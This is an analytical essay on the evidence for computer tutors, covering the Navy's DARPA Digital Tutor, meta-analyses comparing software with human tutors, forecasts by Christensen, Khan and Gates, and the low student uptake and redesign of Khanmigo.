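The strongest evidence for the vendors comes from the US Navy, which could make sure students did the work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid Acuitus to build a computer tutor for new information systems technicians, the sailors who keep a ship's computers and networks running. Most had come straight from high school and knew nothing about the subject.

Acuitus first had leading experts teach the course one-to-one. Over about three years, the company turned their teaching into a curriculum of some 500 core ideas and then into software that replaced the human tutors. Recruits worked through the course in 16 weeks. Even at 30 hours a week, that would be 480 hours, about 14 times what the typical student in the RAND trial did in the first year.

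*DARPA Digital Tutor* (Morrison and Fletcher, 2012) reports data from several later assessments, conducted while the tutor was still changing. In one test, the assessors built networks like those on Navy ships, running the fleet's software, and deliberately broke them. Teams of Digital Tutor graduates completed 104 of the 140 repairs they attempted, according to ZME Science, and outscored experienced sailors.

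Fletcher and Morrison (2014), in *Accelerating Development of Expertise*, assessed the full 16-week course. Its graduates outperformed recruits who had spent 35 weeks in a classroom and sailors who had served for an average of nine years, with effect sizes above three standard deviations. These effects are more than 1.5 times Bloom's figure and much larger than any others in this history.

The number has several limitations. Fletcher and Casebeer (2014), in *A Digital Tutor for Accelerating Technical Expertise*, call the assessment independent. The assessors' institute had not built the tutor, but DARPA paid for both the tutor and the 2012 assessment. Technicians with nine years' service may have had little practice on the faults in the test, as with the Air Force technicians who used SHERLOCK. Shipboard systems are also more uniform than those of most companies, so some of the skills may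 not transfer. The main comparisons were with classroom teaching and experience, so they do not show whether the software matched the experts whose teaching it copied.

Recruits who used the software learned far more than those taught in classrooms, in less than half the time, and showed this by repairing real systems. That advantage is still hard to dismiss. If most of it is genuine, good software can greatly outperform ordinary training when students study full-time for a well-defined job.

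But the Digital Tutor did not spread far. Several hundred sailors took the course over the next few years. Fletcher's *Digital Tutors Accelerate Acquisition of Technical Expertise* describes a workshop in October 2017 where participants agreed that the technology, which had by then existed for several years, was ready for wider and more routine use.

The cost of building it is probably part of the reason. Top experts and programmers spent three years producing a single course, and a tutor for chemistry or French would have needed most of that effort again. The Navy could offset the cost because it paid recruits during training, and each recruit now needed 19 fewer weeks of it. A school saves no money when a child learns algebra early. Schools also cannot give one subject 16 weeks of full-time study.

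Synthesis, a newer company that sells a mathematics tutor for children aged seven to ten, has said that it built on the DARPA research. Matuschak, in *DARPA Digital Tutor*, finds the link hard to see because the children's product does not seem to model knowledge in the same depth. Eric Bailey, who claims much of the credit for the DARPA tutor, has started another company, Exquisitive, with former Acuitus colleagues. It also appears to be working on early mathematics.

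### Two forecasts of adoption

While researchers were finding small effects and light use, some of the best-known forecasts assumed rapid adoption. In 2008 Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School, with Michael Horn and Curtis Johnson, predicted in *Disrupting Class* that half of all American high school courses would be online by 2019.

They reached the date by extrapolation. When a new technology replaces an old one, the ratio of new to old often grows by a steady percentage each year, so the new technology's share follows an S-shaped curve, almost flat at first and then very steep. Online courses made up about 1 per cent of the total in 2007, a ratio of roughly 1 to 99. That ratio had to grow by nearly 50 per cent a year for 12 years to reach 1 to 1 by 2019. On that path online courses would still be below 10 per cent in 2013, so for the first half of the period almost nobody could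 have told from the totals whether the forecast was failing.

Christensen's prediction that half of high school courses would be online was wrong by a wide margin. In the 2017–18 school year, a federal survey found that only about a fifth of public schools offered any course entirely online. That figure includes elementary schools, so it understates the share of high schools that did, but it also counts schools with only one such course, which is far short of half.

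His own theory suggests why the extrapolation failed. He argued that new technologies first spread among people who would otherwise have nothing, such as students whose school did not teach an advanced course or who had to repeat a class they had failed. Online courses did grow quickly among these students. The extrapolation assumed that students who already had a teacher in the room would take up online courses at the same rate, and mostly they did not.

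The pandemic then moved most teaching online within weeks, and in North Carolina most schools stayed remote through 2020–21. A forecast that named 2020 would have seemed correct for a year, but because of the pandemic rather than the curve. The students' usual teachers taught most of those lessons over video, and schools returned to classrooms when they could.

Knewton, which Jose Ferreira founded in 2008, made bolder claims for its software. It sold a system that chose the next piece of a publisher's material for each student based on the student's past answers. In VanLehn's terms this was mostly an outer loop, the part that selects tasks, and Suppes's drills had a simple version of it in 1966. Ferreira nevertheless described Knewton's system in 2015 as a "robot tutor in the sky" that could partly read students' minds.

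Investors put more than $150 million into Knewton. In 2017 the publisher Pearson, Knewton's most important partner, began to phase out its use of the system, and in 2019 another publisher, Wiley, bought what remained of the company for a small fraction of the money invested. Neither the investment nor the sale shows how much students learned from Knewton, though journalists and schools could easily have taken the investment as evidence that they learned a lot.

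## 2011–2025: reviews comparing computer tutors with human tutors

The large field trials mostly compared software with ordinary classes, so they could not show whether it taught as well as a human tutor. In 2011 VanLehn reviewed experiments comparing human tutors, computer tutors and teaching of the same content without a tutor. Human tutoring raised scores by an average of 0.79 standard deviations and intelligent tutoring systems by 0.76, so VanLehn called the systems "nearly as effective as human tutoring".

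Most researchers had expected a much wider gap, because the conventional ranking gave effect sizes of 0.3 for computer-assisted instruction, 1.0 for intelligent tutoring systems and 2.0, Bloom's figure, for human tutors. According to Kulik and Fletcher, VanLehn traced the 1.0 figure to the 1995 article by Anderson and colleagues.

### How often a tutor can respond

The old ranking fitted a theory that VanLehn called the interaction granularity hypothesis. It holds that students learn more when they do less reasoning between the tutor's responses.

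VanLehn's talk *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* includes a problem about a basket of apples. Forty per cent have worms, 25 per cent are rotten inside, and the two are independent. The student has to find the chance that an apple has a worm but no rot. Answer-based software, VanLehn's term for computer-assisted instruction, marks the student's final number right (0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3) or wrong. Step-based software also checks the equations the student writes along the way. Substep-based software can discuss the reasoning behind an equation, usually in a typed dialogue. A human tutor can respond at any point, for example by asking whether the event combines two simpler ones, or by pointing out that the student has written "rot" instead of "not rot".

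A student who has made one mistake in a long chain of reasoning learns little from hearing that the final answer is wrong. In a short chain the mistake is easier to find, and a single hint may be enough for the student to reach the next step. VanLehn also thought that about 20 studies of human tutors gave strong evidence for the value of hints and feedback, but only weak evidence for other explanations of the tutors' success, such as detailed diagnosis or better motivation. Software can give hints and feedback too, so the remaining advantage of human tutors might come from giving them more often.

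### The results of the 2011 review

VanLehn looked for experiments comparing each kind of teaching with every other kind:

| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Average advantage | Statistically reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based software over no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 | 40% |
| Step-based software over no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Substep-based software over no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 | 54% |
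| Human tutors over no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Step-based over answer-based software | 2 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Substep-based over answer-based software | 6 | 0.32 | 33% |
| Human tutors over answer-based software | 1 | −0.04 | 0% |
| Substep-based over step-based software | 11 | 0.16 | 0% |
| Human tutors over step-based software | 10 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Human tutors over substep-based software | 5 | −0.12 | 0% |

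The 0.31 for answer-based software is probably the same evidence for the old belief counted again, because the 1991 review behind that belief also had 165 studies and an average of 0.31.

The effect size of 0.76 is for step-based systems only. Substep-based systems, which are more sophisticated, are also intelligent tutoring systems, and Kulik and Fletcher calculate an average of 0.58 for all 54 comparisons of either kind with no tutoring. The claim that intelligent tutoring systems nearly match human tutors therefore depends on leaving out the substep-based ones.

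### The plateau and the awkward 0.40

VanLehn rejected the granularity hypothesis and proposed a plateau instead. He suggested that students learn more when a tutor responds to their steps and not just their answers, but that responding in finer detail adds nothing. If so, step-based software, substep-based software and human tutors should all teach about equally well.

The most useful evidence for the plateau came from experiments that kept the content the same and changed only the form of the help. A physics tutor called Andes marked each step and explained misunderstood ideas in a paragraph of text. A second version taught the same ideas by asking questions, such as what quantity acceleration measures a change in and what acceleration must be if velocity stays the same. In three experiments with 26, 21 and 12 students, those who had the dialogue did no better than those who read the text,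 though the experiments were too small to establish that the two forms work equally well.

In a series of seven experiments, students wrote short essays explaining physics problems. When a student left out a step or got it wrong, a human tutor discussed it, one of two programs held a dialogue about it, or a third program displayed a written explanation. The human tutors typed their replies on the same kind of screen as one of the dialogue programs used. Students generally learned about the same amount from all of these, and more than from reading a textbook.

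In one exception, students who had never taken physics worked with material written for students who had, and those with human tutors learned more than those who read the explanations. Dialogue may matter most when the material is too hard for the student, which is also when a family is most likely to hire a tutor.

In two experiments, students who only read a text written by the experimenters learned as much as the tutored students. VanLehn could not fully explain this, but thought the readers might have been less tired because they finished much sooner.

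Substep-based software had an effect of only 0.40 over no tutoring, about half that of the simpler step-based kind, and the plateau does not explain why. Kulik and Fletcher attribute the low figure to the comparison groups. In some of the substep experiments, the "untutored" students read text adapted from the software's own dialogues, so they got most of the same explanations. Kulik and Fletcher found an average effect of only 0.18 in six reports that used comparison groups of this kind or had students watch recordings of other people's tutoring. In studies that compared the software with conventional teaching, the two kinds did about equally well, with effects of 0.60 for step-based and 0.63 for substep-based.

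This explanation also weakens the case for parity. Substep-based systems were 0.36 standard deviations worse than step-based ones when each was compared with no tutoring in separate studies, but 0.16 better when the two were compared directly. If differences between studies can shift a result by half a standard deviation, a gap of 0.03 between software and human tutors means very little when it also comes from separate studies.

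VanLehn thought software could get past the plateau. A physics program called Cordillera could either ask the student for the next step or supply it. The researchers first had it choose at random and recorded how much students learned. They then used reinforcement learning, which favours choices that led to better results, to work out when it should do each. Students taught with the resulting rules outscored those taught with random choices by 0.84 standard deviations. Chi, Jordan and VanLehn found in *When is tutorial dialogue more effective than step-based tutoring?* that a fine-grained tutor with effective rules of this kind also outperformed Andes.

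In another experiment, one group learned probability with a program that made them work backwards from the quantity they wanted, while the other used Andes. Both groups then learned physics with Andes. The first group finished 1.17 standard deviations ahead in probability and 1.28 ahead in physics, apparently because they had learned a strategy that carried over to the new subject.

VanLehn concluded from results like these that software "may now be more effective than humans", and predicted that it eventually would be. But the comparison groups in these experiments used other software. The inference that software better than Andes was also better than people relied on earlier findings that Andes taught about as well as human tutors, and those findings were hardly precise enough to support it.

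### How far the human estimate fell

Earlier estimates put human tutors one standard deviation ahead of intelligent tutoring systems. The 2011 review put them 0.03 ahead. It lowered the estimate for human tutors by 1.21 and the estimate for the systems by 0.24. The estimated gap therefore narrowed entirely because of the lower figure for human tutors, since the lower figure for the systems would have widened it on its own.

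The evaluations show no sign that the software improved in the meantime, though it may have. Kulik and Fletcher found an average effect of 0.78 in evaluations published up to 2000, 0.55 in those from 2001 to 2005, and 0.56 in later ones. All nine evaluations that relied only on standardised tests came after 2000, so the fall does not show that the programs got worse.

The new figure for human tutors is also less reliable than the one for software. It rests on ten comparisons, one of them from an early-1980s experiment in Anania's dissertation that supplied half of the evidence for Bloom's two-sigma claim. Kulik and Fletcher report that without this experiment the figure drops from 0.79 to 0.68, below the figure for step-based software.

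The correction itself was justified, given the weaknesses of Bloom's figure, and software had probably been much closer to ordinary human tutors all along.

### Direct comparisons and the claim of 1985

Experiments that compare software directly with human tutors do not depend on either benchmark. In VanLehn's ten comparisons with step-based software, human tutors led by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the difference was statistically reliable in three. In *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes*, Ma, Adesope and colleagues (2014) found five studies, with 404 participants, in which students using software scored on average 0.11 standard deviations lower than students with individual human tutors. In the review of college evaluations, students using software scored 0.25 lower, but only three studies made this comparison.

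All three averages favour human tutors, but the reviews drew on overlapping research, so they are not three separate confirmations. Neither of the last two differences was statistically significant. The 90 per cent confidence interval implied by Ma and colleagues' figures runs from about 0.27 in favour of human tutors to 0.05 in favour of the software, so the result would fail an equivalence test with limits of 0.2.

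*Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors* (Olney, D'Mello and colleagues, 2025) came closer to showing that computer tutors could match human ones. It tested Guru, a program that taught high school biology through conversation with an animated tutor. The researchers had modelled Guru on about 50 hours of sessions with ten expert tutors. Guru explained a topic while asking simple questions, then had the student write a summary. It identified ideas missing from the summary and returned to them in diagrams and further dialogue.

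The experiment took place in autumn 2011, so it tested the generation of software that VanLehn had reviewed. Thirty-four pupils at one American high school took part over nine weeks. They alternated between Guru and a human tutor, in sessions of about 35 minutes on topics their biology teacher had covered the week before. They also took tests on topics they had studied only in class.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Before the session | Straight after | One to two weeks later |
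|---|---|---|---|
| Guru | 41% | 64% | 55% |
| Human tutor | 43% | 63% | 56% |
| Class only | 44% | 49% | 40% |

Olney and colleagues report that, straight after the session, pupils had gained 0.71 standard deviations over their own earlier scores with Guru and 0.66 with human tutors. By the later test, these gains had shrunk to 0.36 and 0.39. Compared with topics studied only in class, the advantage was 0.50 for Guru and 0.44 for human tutors at first, and 0.45 and 0.47 later. The paper places the initial gains in the 99th percentile of effects from earlier reviews, but those reviews mostly measured effects against a comparison group, so the comparison makes both Guru and the human tutors look better than it should.

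Guru and the human tutors did not differ significantly, and the paper reports no equivalence test. A rough calculation from its published statistics suggests that Guru was at most about 0.1 standard deviations worse on either test. The experiment could be this precise with so few pupils because each used both kinds of tutoring and answered many questions. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since the statistical model assumed that every pupil benefited equally from a given kind of tutoring.

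The human tutors in the Guru study were biology students or recent graduates with one day's training, not expert tutors. They taught groups of two to four, while each pupil using Guru worked with it alone. Olney and colleagues cite research suggesting that small groups do not make typical tutors less effective. They also note that the expert tutors they had observed did not follow a fixed plan, so an experiment that prescribes the content would put expert tutors at a disadvantage.

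By these standards, the 1985 claim that software could match human tutors was nearly true. Good software could teach nearly as much as ordinary human tutors, and perhaps as much, over a few hours of work on well-defined material. Later results did not support the claim for skilled tutors or for education in general.

Much of that limit came from the need to anticipate a student's steps. In *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, VanLehn (2012) wrote that software could check whether an essay on why the sky is blue included the right physics, but could help with an essay on why the blues are popular only in matters such as grammar, because nobody could predict the steps of the argument.

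### Why the reviews disagree

Reviews of much the same research have reached very different conclusions about how well intelligent tutoring systems work. In 2013 Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, found average effect sizes between 0.01 and 0.09 in school mathematics. A year later Ma and colleagues reported 0.41 across all subjects and ages, and in 2016 Kulik and Fletcher reported a median of 0.66.

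| Review | Software included | Comparison group | Narrower tests | Standardised tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper | School mathematics programs, some of them answer-based | Ordinary classes | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Ma and colleagues | Programs that model several aspects of the student | Any other teaching | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Kulik and Fletcher | Programs that help during a problem | Conventional teaching | 0.73 | 0.13 |

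Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper used a broad definition that included several products from the federal study, such as Larson Algebra and Plato Algebra. Kulik and Fletcher regard these products as answer-based and left them out. They also object that some of the studies compared groups whose scores already differed by about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations before teaching began.

Much of the disagreement disappears when the reviews are compared on the same subject and the same kind of test. Kulik and Fletcher found an average effect of 0.40 in 18 studies of school mathematics, compared with Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's 0.03. But Kulik and Fletcher's average was 0.72 in studies that used only locally written tests and 0.10 in those that used only standardised tests, which is not far from 0.03.

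Length of use also seems to matter. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found an average effect of 0.26 when students used the software for less than a school year and −0.01 when they used it for a year or more. Short studies may measure students while the software is still new to them, or test them on the few topics it has just taught. Studies in peer-reviewed journals averaged 0.30 and other reports −0.01, so the software would have looked much more effective to someone who relied on journals.

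Kulik and Fletcher gave every evaluation equal weight, from the smallest, with 24 students, to the largest, with 9,840. This raised their average result, which fell to 0.50 when larger studies counted for more. They sensibly chose equal weights because nearly all the large studies tested one product, Cognitive Tutor, which would otherwise have dominated a review of the whole field.

They also excluded results from implementations they considered poor, including the first year of the RAND algebra trial, so only the better second year entered their main analysis. The median of 0.66 is therefore a reasonable estimate of the software's effect when experienced people use it, but the effect is likely to be smaller in a school buying it for the first time.

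Ma and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the others, because they found no difference between researchers' own tests and standardised ones. Weighting may again explain part of the discrepancy. When they gave large studies much more influence, the averages became 0.40 on researchers' tests and 0.27 on standardised ones. The studies also differed, and seven of Kulik and Fletcher's nine evaluations with only standardised tests were of Cognitive Tutor, so their figure of 0.13 may partly reflect how that one product did in American schools.

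Studies that gave the same students both kinds of test avoid this problem, and they support Kulik and Fletcher. In one evaluation of Cognitive Tutor, seventh-graders gained 0.71 on a local problem-solving test and 0.18 on multiple-choice questions from national and state exams.

Ma and colleagues also included studies with weaker designs. The average effect was 0.31 in randomised studies and 0.54 in studies that neither randomised students nor adjusted for earlier differences between the groups. The comparison group made an even larger difference. The average effect was 0.44 when software users were compared with students in large classes, but only 0.05 when they were compared with students taught by a person in small groups.

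### The falling standard for human tutors

Kulik and Fletcher concluded that software was already more effective than human tutoring, because their median effect size of 0.66 was well above the 0.40 typical of five reviews of human tutors. But most of the software evaluations used narrow tests, and more than half took place in colleges or other settings beyond high school, whereas most of the reviews of human tutors covered schoolchildren.

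Olney and colleagues compared software with human tutors on the same kind of test and reached the opposite conclusion. Software's effect size was 0.73 on narrow tests, almost 90 per cent of the human tutors' 0.84, but 0.13 on broad tests, about half of the human tutors' 0.27. The human figures come from the 1982 review of peer tutoring.

Estimates for human tutors have continued to fall. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan first reported 0.37, then 0.29 in the peer-reviewed version of their review. Kraft, Schueler and Falken later reported 0.16 to 0.21 for large American programmes.

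Kulik and Fletcher's 0.13 on standardised tests is a fairer comparison for these numbers than VanLehn's 0.76, which would make software look four times as effective as human tutors. The human estimates fell partly because researchers moved from short experiments with narrow tests to large programmes with broad tests, and software's results fall with the same change. An effect of 0.13 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 55th, compared with the 56th to 58th for large human tutoring programmes.

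The remaining gap is small, and a computer tutor could close it without teaching as well as Aristotle. None of these averages isolates the skilled private tutor Suppes had in mind. In the 1982 review, the average effect was 0.41 for trained tutors and 0.36 for untrained ones, which suggests that training adds little, but a schoolchild with some training is not comparable to an experienced professional.

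## 2023–2026: predictions for chatbot tutors, their use and tutoring jobs

Until the 2020s, most computer tutors could follow a student only through steps their designers had anticipated. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could respond to almost anything a student typed, and a new round of predictions followed. The best known came from Sal Khan, whose non-profit Khan Academy offers free lessons and exercises online, and from Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft.

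### What Khan and Gates predicted

In his 2023 TED talk *How AI Could Save (Not Destroy) Education*, Khan said that AI would give "every student on the planet" an "amazing personal tutor". He cited Bloom's finding of a two-standard-deviation gain from tutoring and described Khanmigo, the chatbot his organisation had just launched, as one of "the first moves" towards achieving that gain for everyone. He thought education was "at the cusp" of probably its biggest positive transformation ever, but set no date.

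In *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, Meyer attributes to Khan the more precise forecast that AI tools would cut 90 per cent of teachers' administrative tasks by the end of 2024. A year later, Meyer writes, Khan moved the date to 2034. Meyer makes mathematics software at Amplify, another education company, and criticizes chatbot tutors, so he isn't a neutral source. If his account is right, Khan's first forecast failed, and the new one can't be checked for years.

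Another of Khan's short-range forecasts did better. Sternlicht (2023), in *Khan Academy's founder says AI 'coaches' will soon submit essays to teachers*, reported in December that he expected AI to hand in essays instead of students. Within a year Khan Academy had launched Writing Coach, which works through an essay with the student and gives the teacher a record of how the student wrote it. The product is close to what he described, although the student still hands in the essay.

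In Edutopia's *How AI Will Impact the Future of Teaching* (2024), Khan gave a longer timeline for the tutor itself, predicting that within five or ten years bots would support students almost exactly as he had once tutored his cousins over the internet. His example of a great education was Aristotle teaching Alexander the Great, the same pair Suppes had chosen in 1966.

Gates's best-known forecast, that AI would teach children within 18 months, combines two remarks he made in a conversation at an April 2023 conference. He said that over the next 18 months AI would "come in as a teacher's aide and give feedback on writing", and would then improve what software could do in mathematics. He also said that AI would get to be "as good a tutor as any human ever could", but he gave no date for that. GeekWire correctly reported the second remark as a prediction of what would happen eventually. Other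 outlets combined the two. NDTV's *Bill Gates Predicts AI Will Teach Children To Read And Write* (2023), for example, put the deadline for teaching children at 18 months.

His actual 18-month forecast was modest and roughly right. By November 2024 Writing Coach was giving feedback on drafts, and Khan told Edutopia that Khanmigo's error rate in mathematics tutoring had fallen from 6 or 7 per cent to about 3. Earlier that year the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Khanmigo made mistakes in basic arithmetic.

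In a television interview in February 2025, Gates predicted that great tutoring and great medical advice would become free and commonplace "over the next decade" (Grabien, *Bill Gates*, transcript). Fortune (2025) reported that he imagined AI doing almost everything, apart from a few jobs such as playing professional baseball. His tutoring forecast is about supply, so it could come true by 2035 even if most children didn't use the tutors.

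| Forecast | Date of forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan: a personal AI tutor for every student | 2023 | No date | Many students have access, but few of them use Khanmigo |
| Gates: AI feedback on writing, then better help with mathematics | April 2023 | About October 2024 | Largely right about capability |
| Gates: AI as good as any human tutor | April 2023 | No date | Some support from the GRE trial, which did not test schoolchildren |
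| Khan, according to Meyer: 90 per cent less administrative work for teachers | By 2024 | End of 2024, later 2034 | Missed the first date |
| Khan: support almost identical to his tutoring of his cousins | November 2024 | 2029 to 2034 | Not yet due |
| Gates: great tutoring free and commonplace | February 2025 | 2035 | Not yet due |

Both men had an interest in the outcome. Khan ran Khan Academy, which made Khanmigo. Gates co-founded Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, and his foundation was an early donor to Khan Academy. Tes, a British education magazine, lists a $1.5 million grant from the foundation and $2 million from Google. OpenAI's leaders approached Khan in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was public, hoping that Khan Academy would show the technology's benefits. A host of the Chicago Booth podcast *Should Chatbots Teach Our Children?* suggested that OpenAI wanted to make its product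 seem harmless.

By August 2026 Gates was less optimistic. In an essay quoted in *Bill Gates' Stark Warning on AI in Education* (Walsh, 2026), he still expected AI to let people learn more than ever, but warned that it "could also lead to many people learning less". He cited a 2025 study that linked heavier use of AI with less critical thinking, especially among young people.

### Forecasting contests and sceptics

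Forecasters with less at stake have mostly asked narrower questions. In *When will the first major tech company offer a university course* (2024), users of the forecasting website Metaculus estimated when a big technology company would first offer a course taught mainly by AI. Their median answer was April 2030, and they gave a 45 per cent chance that it would not happen by the end of January 2031. Only 14 people took part, and the forecast did not cover how much students would learn from such a course.

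The Education in 2028 contest, which offered $25,000 in prizes according to AI for Education's *AI + Education Weekly Update*, came closer to Khan's claim about administrative work. Meyer, one of the judges, writes in *Why Teaching is Harder When the Math is Easier* that entrants in one track had to predict the percentage of lesson planning, grading and communication with parents that teachers would routinely delegate to AI by the end of 2028. That is easier to score than most predictions about tutors, although a teacher who delegates a task may still spend time checking the result.

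The sceptics argued mainly from the forecasters' past record. Ravitch (2023) wrote within days of Gates's talk that none of his educational predictions had yet succeeded. deBoer complained that Khan had said for more than a decade that his videos would revolutionise education, and that they had not. Audrey Watters, whose newsletter appears in NEPC's *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too*, made a similar complaint in late 2024, after Khanmigo featured on the television programme *60 Minutes*. The sceptics were right to doubt that a revolution was close, but they seldom gave a date or a number either, so their predictions are hard to compare with the optimists'.

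Gates himself warned in the April 2023 conversation that AI would not immediately help with motivation. He had once expected unlimited online practice to transform mathematics, at least for persistent students, but had found that such students were "a very, very small percentage".

### What language models changed

In his TED talk, Khan showed a student expanding a bracket incorrectly. Khanmigo asked the student to explain the working and suggested that the student had probably not multiplied both terms in the bracket by −2. A cognitive tutor could have diagnosed the same error, but only if somebody had written a rule for it. Khanmigo could also explain why only one of two clouds was moving in a student's computer program. It could play Jay Gatsby for a student who wanted to know why he keeps staring at a green light.

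A language model can do this because it has learned to predict text from a very large amount of writing, so nobody has to enter facts about Argentina or *The Great Gatsby* one at a time, as Carbonell's team did for SCHOLAR. Khan Academy gave the model the exercise on the student's screen and instructed it not to reveal the answer. The model also wrote hidden notes before each reply. In one, it wrote that the student's answer differed from its own and that it should ask how the student got there without pointing out a mistake. Khan said the notes made the chatbot dramatically more accurate. A second AI moderated the conversation, and teachers could read it.

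Building Khanmigo took many people six or seven months, by Khan's account. The Navy's Digital Tutor had taken about three years for a single course. This comparison slightly overstates the chatbot's advantage, because Khan Academy already had a large library of human-written exercises and videos. AI had made tutoring dialogue much easier to produce, but a good curriculum still needed human authors. Khan later acknowledged in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that AI was still not good at producing material on the spot that matched official curriculum standards.

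At first, Khanmigo also stayed in a corner of the screen until a student asked it a question, whereas older tutors such as the first LISP tutor stepped in whether or not the student wanted help. Students learning LISP had done well enough with feedback only on request, but they were working through a set series of exercises, while a 13-year-old could ignore Khanmigo.

### How much students used Khanmigo

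For many schools, cost was not a serious obstacle. According to Meyer, Microsoft paid for Khanmigo licences for teachers in 49 countries, a foundation committed $2 million to help schools in Palm Beach County buy them, and schools in Indiana could apply for $50,000 in state funds.

Meyer quotes Khan Academy as projecting "a million or two million" Khanmigo users in a year, and a month later 500,000 to a million. Jansepar (2024), who led Khan Academy's work on AI, reported about 200,000 learners and teachers with paid access, roughly half of them through school districts. According to Edutopia, more than 600,000 students and teachers in the United States were piloting Khanmigo by November 2024. Some of them may hardly have used it.

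Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only about 15 per cent of students with access to Khanmigo engaged with it. Uptake in the strict sense was presumably lower. The same page reports an average of 269,000 interactions on weekdays in the 2025–26 school year and more than 108 million in total since the launch in 2023. Use probably grew, since the weekday figure comes to about 48 million a year over 180 school days, while the total averages about 36 million a year over three years. But an interaction might be a single message, and the total could be this large even if most students never typed anything.

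In April 2026 Khan discussed these results with Chalkbeat, in an interview that the Star-Telegram reprinted as *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he said. "They just didn't use it much." He compared Khanmigo to a tutor who waits at the back of a classroom for students to ask for help, which a few will do but most won't.

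Khan had made the same comparison in November 2024, when he guessed that about 15 per cent of a class would approach a tutor who waited at the back of the room, even an outstanding one. Khan Academy later reported the same percentage for Khanmigo. He had already seen how students behaved in the pilots, but his guess was still a much better guide to how much students would use the tutor than his TED talk.

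At Hobart High School in Indiana, one of the first schools to adopt Khanmigo, a geometry teacher liked the tutor's encouraging tone but found that her students didn't care for Khanmigo. It sometimes made mistakes, and it wouldn't give them the answer. She has stopped using it in class. A few of her most advanced students used AI to learn new topics, but more used it to find answers. Her superintendent was more positive and said students had become much better at asking Khanmigo questions.

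### Why most students did not ask

Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, blamed students' questions, because a chatbot can respond only to what a student types and "students aren't great at asking questions well". In a webinar that Meyer quotes, she said that students were typing "IDK" ("I don't know") more often than Khan Academy would like. Meyer disagrees, since young children ask questions all day. He thinks it more likely that chatbots are bad at inviting and understanding questions.

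Mishra (2026) argues in *Why Sal Khan't* that students had no reason to ask the chatbot questions. He used to play audiences a clip in which Khan describes preparing a video by reading, drawing maps and timelines, and calling biologists to find out why a layer of tissue around a nerve makes the signal travel faster. Khan works this hard because he has a video to make. A student with a set of exercises and a chatbot has no such purpose, so the chatbot only offers a more efficient way to do something the student doesn't care about.

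Two pieces of evidence favour a motivational explanation, although neither is conclusive. The first is a RAND survey, described by Meyer, that asked students which AI tools their teachers recommended and which ones they used. Teachers recommended Khanmigo more than any other tool, but students used ordinary ChatGPT. Evidently they could type something into a chatbot when it would give them what they wanted. But copying a homework problem into ChatGPT is easier than explaining what you find confusing about it, so DiCerbo may still be partly right.

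The other is Amira, a reading tutor that listens to a child reading aloud and responds to mistakes, so it does not depend on questions. Yet in Stanford SCALE's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, Susanna Loeb, who directs a tutoring research centre at Stanford, said of such tools that "the take-up is very low". She added that there was no solid research showing that AI tutoring could work at scale in the United States. Some states are nevertheless spending millions of dollars on Amira and other virtual tutors.

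The same article describes two children in New Mexico who met Amira in a summer reading programme. When the daughter stumbled over "usually", the program had her repeat the word and spend time on its meaning. Her mother said the girl already knew the meaning and had only failed to sound the word out. Better software might have helped her. Her brother looked at the screen and refused to begin, so he never found out how good the program was. Boston University has chosen Amira from 32 applicants for an independent randomised trial, which should provide better evidence than these anecdotes.

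### The redesign and Khan's reply

Khan Academy responded by changing Khanmigo to offer help while a student is working on a problem, without waiting for a question. The new version treats students differently before and after their first attempt. It also receives information about which skills a student has mastered and can suggest reviewing an earlier topic. Many of these features resemble those of cognitive tutors. Khan Academy piloted the changes in a few districts and planned to give them to all its partner districts in the summer of 2026.

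Meyer reads the redesign as an admission of failure. Khanmigo began as a small circle in the corner of the page, later asked students whether they needed help one second after the page loaded, and finally became a chat window that was always open. He asks why Khanmigo had to be made so prominent if it was so valuable. His conclusion seems too quick, because good human tutors also approach students who don't ask for help, and most of the Chicago students who were offered human tutoring did not take it up either. Low demand for a tutor does not show that it teaches badly.

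The redesign should help show why students held back. Prompts should produce many more real conversations if students didn't know what to ask, but mostly more replies of "IDK" if they didn't want to learn the material. Khan Academy is now tracking whether students can solve the next problem on their own after getting help. It describes the early results as promising but gives no figures, and solving the next problem in a set is a very narrow test.

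Some people took Khan's interview to mean that AI tutoring had failed, but he later wrote that he had neither said nor believed that. He meant that the first version had not changed learning as much as many had hoped. For students who engaged, he said, Khanmigo questioned their reasoning and "behaved like a human tutor". A tutor can work well for the few students who use it and still make little difference to a school. He also conceded that a tutor that could see and discuss a student's drawings, which he had demonstrated with his son in May 2024, was only now becoming possible outside a demonstration.

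In *Credit the Educators, Not Just the Technology*, Khan gave most of the credit for successful schools to their staff. He reported that nearly 70 per cent of students in the North Ward of Newark, New Jersey, engaged deeply with Khan Academy, far above the 5 per cent that critics cite, and attributed the difference to committed school leaders. He had picked out a successful area, so this comparison alone proves little. A randomised trial in Uttar Pradesh, India, provides better evidence. Schools that received only the software logged a few minutes of practice a week, while schools that also had a full-time employee to ensure pupils used it logged more than six times as much. Both examples concern Khan Academy's exercises, not its chatbot, but the chatbot also depends on getting students to start.

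### Paid tutors and teachers

The Indian schools had to add a staff member, rather than replace one, to benefit from the software. Khan has never predicted that his products would replace teachers. In THE Journal's *What AI Gets Right and How It Will Be Used in* (2025), he wrote that no technology could replace the human connection teachers provide, and that AI would save them time. Gates went further on television that month, saying that people would not be needed "for most things". In his 2026 essay, he was milder about schools and expected AI to free teachers to work with students individually or in small groups.

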